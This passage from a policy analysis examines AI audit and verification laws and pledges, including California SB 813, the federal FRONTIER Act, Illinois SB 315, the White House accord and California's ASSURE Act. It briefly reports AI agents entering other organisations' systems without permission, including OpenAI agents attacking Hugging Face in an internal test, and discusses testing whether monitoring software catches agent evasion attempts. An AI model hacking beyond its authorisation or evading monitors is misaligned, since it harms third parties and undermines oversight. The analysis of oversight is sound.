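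Suppose a patient sues the developer because Heron gave her dangerous medical advice. She could have overcome the presumption by showing that the developer was careless, but the developer would have held much of the evidence. Under SB 813 as passed, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The developer can show the audit to the jury, and the patient's lawyer can argue that it was poor.

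| | Early version | July 2026 version | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | By the attorney general, for three years at a time | By a state agency, using criteria from a new seven-member commission | By the Government Operations Agency, with no fixed term |
| Basis of assessment | The private body's own plan for keeping risk acceptable | State standards, with a minimum tier and an advanced tier | Measures and methods that the verifier proposes |
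| Effect in a lawsuit | Court presumes reasonable care if the product was certified | Audit is relevant but not conclusive | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The July version came closest to Hadfield's model, because the commission would have written standards for the verifiers to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, a trade association, feared that California's definition of good practice would conflict with those of other states. Legislators then dropped the commission and the two tiers. The state Senate, which had passed an earlier version by 31 to 7, approved the final one by 37 to 0.

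Removing the legal presumption is easier to defend, because the presumption would have rewarded developers for obtaining certificates before anyone knew whether a certificate predicted safety. But the law now offers developers little in return for an expensive examination, so few may volunteer.

Virginia has gone less far than California, and has directed a legislative commission to study licensing IVOs and recommend a bill.

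### The Great American AI Act

In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would make verification compulsory for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license the verifiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office.

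Under the draft, a verifier would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework and assess whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The assessment would correct the main weakness of a compliance audit, because a verifier could object, for example, that Heron's developer had set its threshold for extra safeguards too high.

Developers would have to give verifiers sufficient access to company materials, and the verifiers would report to CAISI. CAISI could revoke a licence if a verifier lost its independence, used obsolete methods or broke the rules. According to Hadfield, if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

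For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws on developing AI models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Republican representative Chip Roy calling this a "non-starter". The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that many observers expected the draft to fail.

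In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its main provisions on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes several changes. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit, but only very large ones would also need an IVO. These are companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development, measured over three years. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

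The FRONTIER Act defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is hard to apply. If Heron might speed up the search for new medicines but also has a small chance of helping someone cause a mass poisoning, a verifier's technical skill can help it estimate the benefit and the risk, but doesn't give it any special authority to decide how many lives are worth risking for the medicines. Hadfield praises the June draft for leaving that decision to the government, so the officials who write the rules would need to make the standard much more specific.

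LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, and lists no further action by early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the full House hadn't yet taken up any of the AI bills its committees had approved. Neither the Great American AI Act nor the FRONTIER Act was law in December 2026. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

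If it did pass, states could no longer impose new duties on developers for third-party auditing or independent verification. SB 813 might survive because it imposes no such duties.

### Competition for developers' business

SB 813 lets developers choose and pay their verifiers, and the federal proposals would also have developers hire their own. Competition is supposed to improve the verifiers' methods, but it may also reward leniency, as it did in Gujarat even though the auditors there were officially certified.

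Banning payment by result removes the most direct incentive to favour a developer, but leaves others. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises a voluntary standard for AI evaluators because it overlooks pending job offers and can't remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back. The March text of AB 1405 would have dealt with most job offers by making auditors wait a year before accepting them, but it did nothing about repeat business. The FRONTIER Act could make verifiers more dependent on repeat business, since probably only a few developers are large enough to need an IVO, and a verifier that lost one of them would lose much of its market.

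Supporters reply that licensing and reputation will keep verifiers honest. The Transparency Coalition points out that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, as the Enron scandal destroyed Arthur Andersen. But reputation works only if someone discovers the bad audit, and perhaps nobody will repeat a confidential test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, to report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. These reports might reveal that verifiers are generally lenient, but they probably wouldn't expose a particular false audit.

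The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to provide accreditation and funding, as an alternative to developers hiring their own verifiers. SB 813 requires less financial independence than Anthropic wants, since Anthropic favours pooled or government funding.

### Approval before the tests exist

A licence is a public assurance that its holder can do the job, but AI verifiers don't yet agree on how to do it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) called work on AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc. Fathom's own *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes AI evaluation as a new discipline and observes that other assurance professions took decades to develop. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the licensing rules.

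Hadfield replies that private verifiers are needed "because the tests don't exist yet". Government money and licences would create demand for better tests, and CAISI could remove verifiers whose methods had fallen behind. She compares verification to an independent crash test.

This is a good argument for paying people to develop tests and making developers give them access, but a weaker one for letting the same people certify products now. Crash tests are useful because engineers know roughly how the forces on a dummy relate to human injuries, and there is no comparable knowledge for loss of control of an AI system. Hadfield cites the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, a model the federal government ordered Anthropic to withdraw days after its release. A licensed verifier could have examined the government's evidence, which Anthropic said it had barely seen. But without an agreed test,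 the verifier's verdict would have been another opinion alongside the government's and Anthropic's.

Anthropic argued in 2024 that building a prototype was the way to find out which testing rules would work. California could still treat SB 813 as a prototype, but legislators removed the clause in the July version that allowed pilot programmes to check whether the standards were effective. The agency could partly compensate by approving verifiers only for claims they can show they can test, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

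### Whom a certificate protects

In a post, the Center for Democracy and Technology sets out eight conditions for effective third-party assessment. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

The federal proposals are vulnerable to the second of these failures. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to harm himself would fall outside a verifier's main task, and so would hiring software that discriminated against thousands of applicants. Hadfield would leave everyday risks to voluntary state schemes, but these cover only the companies that choose to join. Supporters can reasonably answer that a new profession should begin with the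 worst dangers, and the bill leaves states free to regulate how people use AI.

California has dropped the presumption of reasonable care from SB 813, which reduces the danger that the bill will shield companies from liability. The bill also requires the agency to state on its website that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI product. But customers may never read that notice, and a developer can still advertise that a state-approved verifier examined its model.

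The Great American AI Act would instead protect the verifiers, making them immune from claims for losses caused by a model they have audited. This might persuade small firms to audit dangerous models. But a verifier that wrongly approved Heron would owe the victims nothing, so only the risk to its licence and reputation would make it careful. If a state also presumed that certified developers had taken care, as SB 813 once would have, the victims could find it hard to recover anything from either the developer or the verifier.

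Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the Center for Democracy and Technology's post, argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe and wants audits that can change what companies do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this than California's SB 813, because a verifier's warning could lead the commerce secretary to suspend a model. Under SB 813, a developer that receives a bad report can still release the model.

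## Illinois and the White House accord: an audit duty and an audit pledge

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California's law on verifiers leaves that choice to each developer. Twelve weeks after the signing, six technology companies promised at the White House to bring in outside auditors voluntarily. Most of the six will probably also be subject to the Illinois law.

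### What Illinois requires

Most of SB 315's content comes from other states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that its definitions and thresholds closely follow California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which must have revenue above $500 million, according to MS Law Group (2026). These companies must publish a safety framework, update it every year and publish a report before they release a new or substantially changed model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days.

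The audit is the main addition. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois goes further on audits than California or New York, whose RAISE Act doesn't require one. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor must be qualified and independent, with no financial interest in the developer, and checks whether the developer has complied with its own framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the results. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) adds that the Act sets requirements for access and record-keeping, and exempts some information from the state's freedom of information law.

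The developer still hires the auditor, and presumably pays her. The rule on financial interests should exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear how it would apply to a firm like Accenture, which is both a large customer of Anthropic and its evaluator. The rule also doesn't remove an auditor's hope of being hired again the next year. In Gujarat, a reputation for leniency brought auditors more work even though the state had certified them.

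Illinois has avoided one of the main weaknesses of New York City's law on hiring software, under which employers could decide for themselves that they didn't need an audit. A developer can't easily hide revenue of $500 million, and so few frontier AI developers earn that much, whether from AI or other business, that the attorney general could check whether each one has published a report.

A developer that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring a case. The first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and trivial for Google. The audit report may therefore matter more than the fine, because it should show whether the developer skipped a test it had promised to run.

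Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The framework and audit provisions take effect later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), and the audits begin on 1 January 2028. Auditors therefore have almost 18 months from the signing of the law to prepare. California's July 2025 draft would have given them until 2030, but legislators later dropped the audit duty.

### Whether the audit tests safety

Latham & Watkins calls the examinations that Illinois now requires "compliance audits", while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls them "safety audits". "Compliance audits" is more accurate, because the auditor checks whether the developer kept its own promises. Heron, the imaginary model that broke into a practice network thirty times in a hundred, would pass in Illinois because its developer had promised extra safeguards only if it succeeded more than fifty times.

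SB 315 limits the developer's freedom by listing the subjects a framework must address. They include catastrophic risks and how to reduce them, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of models that the company uses internally. Covering internal use is valuable because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. An Illinois auditor could check whether a developer had monitored such agents as it said it would, but she would be checking them against limits that the developer had set.

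An annual audit may also give developers a reason to make their next framework vaguer. If Heron's framework sets a limit of fifty break-ins, an auditor can show that the developer exceeded it. If the developer promises only "appropriate safeguards", almost any safeguard will pass. Publication provides some protection, because outsiders can compare the old and new versions and complain. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, would go further by having a verifier judge whether the framework itself was good enough.

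One practical advantage of using the company's own framework is that it can change without a new law. In September, US House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had helped make an earlier set of congressional AI proposals obsolete. A fixed technical limit written into the Illinois statute in 2026 might also have become obsolete by the first audit in 2028.

### The four promises in the accord

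President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, also signed.

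Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of "controls and audits" that each company promised. The company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they don't hack into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board will receive everyone's reports and make sure the company acts on them.

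The promise about hacking follows several incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. The board committee addresses the problem of companies ignoring staff concerns. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach. Under the accord, staff and outside auditors with such concerns would have a route to the board that doesn't depend on the managers responsible for a release.

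The accord's outside assessment may also have a broader purpose than the Illinois audit. Suppose Heron promises in its framework to use software to monitor the model's actions. An Illinois auditor could pass Heron because it had installed the software and assigned staff to run it. Under the accord, the assessor would check whether the monitoring is "operating as intended", and so would have to test whether the software catches anything. METR's test of Anthropic's monitors was an assessment of this kind. But the company still decides what its controls are intended to do, so they could all work as intended and still be too weak.

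| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The six companies that signed |
| What the auditor assesses | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Whether the developer's controls and monitoring work as intended |
| Independence | No financial interest in the developer | "Independent", but without a definition |
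| Who receives the report | State officials; the public gets a summary and a redacted version | An independent committee of the board |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |
| Timing | Annual audits from 1 January 2028 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for completing an audit |

### A promise without penalties

The accord creates no legal duties. Johnson called it a statement of voluntary commitments (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump described it as "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which normally acts when a company misleads consumers about its products.

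Trump defended self-policing partly by arguing that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily, and Eric Schmidt argued much the same in 2023. That argument is hard to reconcile with the accord, under which outsiders are to examine the companies' controls for a board committee. Outsiders who can do that can also do it for a regulator.

The government has kept some pressure on the companies by setting up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the task force had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force didn't announce a penalty, but a company that hopes for federal contracts or favourable export decisions may not want to risk ignoring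 the warning.

The original accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some when they met the task force on 3 December, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news outlet Semafor as still calling the accord "nonbinding". By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for introducing technical controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

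The auditors will be in place a month before the standards for the controls they will assess, which is awkward. Companies might ask their new auditors to help write the standards, which would save time but could leave the auditors judging their own work. Desai gives almost the same example of a conflict of interest, in which a firm assesses controls it helped to design.

As of early December, the published commitments didn't specify the auditors or the standard they would use. The accord doesn't define who is qualified. Because it accepts an "auditor or evaluator", Anthropic could argue that its contract with Accenture already satisfies the promise, and another company could appoint a small consultancy for a few weeks. Both companies would meet the deadline. Stan notes that there is no date by which the auditors must finish their work. Under the four layers, the results go to the board, with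 no mention of publication. The public may therefore learn that every company has hired an auditor but not what the auditors found.

Under the pledge, the companies are to have auditors a year before Illinois requires an audit. If these auditors start promptly and some of their reports become public, the state will have real examples to learn from. But the pledge is as vague about access and timing as the Bletchley testing agreement, under which some companies took months to cooperate.

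### Who supports compulsory audits

The audit duty had support from both parties in Illinois. The House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said in a statement published by Illinois Senate Democrats that the law would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". California's legislators had removed a similar duty from SB 53 eight months earlier, and the science of auditing did not change enough in between to explain the difference. Illinois was willing to require audits while the auditing profession was still developing, as California had been in July 2025.

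AI companies have become more supportive of outside audits, though not always of laws that require them. In 2024, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required third-party compliance audits and imposed much stricter duties as well. In September 2026, leaders of all three signed an accord in which they promised outside assessment and agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The accord leaves them free to oppose any particular bill. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and Amodei said that how to address the risks was still under discussion.

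In 2023 Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman, who now heads Microsoft AI, warned against over-regulating AI before politicians understood it. Microsoft did not sign the accord, but in December 2026 Suleyman called on governments to write a definition of "the safe frontier" into law during 2027, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). That would demand much more of lawmakers than an audit rule, because they would have to decide which kinds of development are safe.

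Academics disagree about the voluntary approach. In NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California says the accord is meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. His colleague Robin Jia doubts that the public should trust self-policing so much, because the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers will reduce the risks. The article also notes that companies were already taking some of the promised steps, so the accord may have changed less than the signing ceremony suggested.

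Another concern is that audits will entrench the largest companies. Desai warns that assurance could become too expensive for smaller developers. A rough calculation supports her. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a limited audit of one AI system costs $300,000 to $600,000. That is at most 0.12% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold, but 6–12% for one with revenue of $5 million. Illinois mostly avoids this problem by exempting smaller companies from the audit.

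The accord could also favour large companies through the standards it produces. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. If a law later adopted those standards, six of the richest companies in the industry would have written the rules for their smaller competitors. They have useful expertise, but they have a reason to prefer standards that suit their own systems. A public process that includes small developers and outside researchers would reduce this risk.

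Assessment firms have the most direct interest in an audit requirement. Desai's company, Schellman, sells AI assurance, so her proposals for accreditation and minimum qualifications would probably bring it business and exclude some competitors. But she is right that the accord doesn't define independence or explain how companies should handle conflicts of interest, and that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She also wants assessors to disclose their other business with a developer before they begin, and to state in the report what they left out.

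### A proposal to station auditors inside the companies

California may soon go further than Illinois. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026). Two advocacy groups, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, sponsor the bill. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that it would station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) adds that it would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

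Auditors inside a company could notice problems that annual visitors would miss. They could see a model before its release, ask staff about a decision while they still remembered the reasons, and find out quickly if someone relaxed a safeguard. The main danger is that the auditors would come to think like the people they work beside, as Maurice Chiodo fears will happen to embedded evaluators. Rotating the auditors regularly might help, as might giving them a right to report directly to the state. California's new register of AI auditors could supply candidates and track complaints about them.

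In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reads AI bills in detail, strongly endorses the ASSURE Act but expects legislators to correct some technical faults. He thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author, which improves the bill's chances. Governor Gavin Newsom will not decide on it because his term ends in January 2027.

The ASSURE Act looks moderate beside some of the other bills from the same day. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that companies can use for AI research and delay their use of new models in that research. Mowshowitz endorses this bill too, though he says he wouldn't have a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. SB 27 would require officials to set limits for an industry they don't yet understand well, while the ASSURE Act would help people learn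 about it. Legislators who worry about regulating in ignorance therefore have more reason to support the auditors than the limits.

Congress could still override the states. Newsweek points out that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with some of California's new proposals. The act might also remove the Illinois audit duty.

### What an auditor can certify without agreed standards

Auditors in Illinois and under the accord will have to start work before anyone has agreed on how to measure the most serious risks. They can still verify facts about events and records. For example, an auditor can confirm that Heron's developer ran the network test before release, counted thirty break-ins and gave the board the results two weeks in advance. Another auditor with the same access should reach the same answer.

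She can also measure how well a control works under stated conditions. If testers make 200 attempts to get past Heron's monitoring software and it catches 180, she can report a 90% detection rate for those attempts. She can't assume the software will catch 90% of a real agent's attempts, because the agent may use methods the testers didn't think of. A report that gave only the percentage would mislead its readers.

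She can't certify that the remaining 10% is acceptable, because that is a political decision, or that Heron is safe, because that would take better tests than researchers have. Ajeya Cotra's objection to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI therefore applies to any Illinois auditor who tries to give a general verdict.

Financial accounting has a suitable format, the "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, in which the accountant carries out a specified list of checks and reports the findings but gives no overall opinion. An AI auditor could likewise list each promise in the framework, describe how she checked it, and record which promises were too vague to check. Adding one of AVERI's assurance levels would show readers how thorough the work had been.

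Some partial standards exist. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC that combines an established examination of a company's security controls with technical tests of its AI agents. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter, which suits a changing product better than Illinois's annual audit. But a standard for agents that businesses buy won't necessarily reveal whether an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon.

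The Illinois law could gradually improve this situation if its published reports explain the auditors' methods. Researchers found the faults in New York City's hiring audits by comparing dozens of public reports, and they could do the same for frontier AI if the developers don't redact too much. They won't be able to do this with audits under the accord unless the companies choose to publish them.
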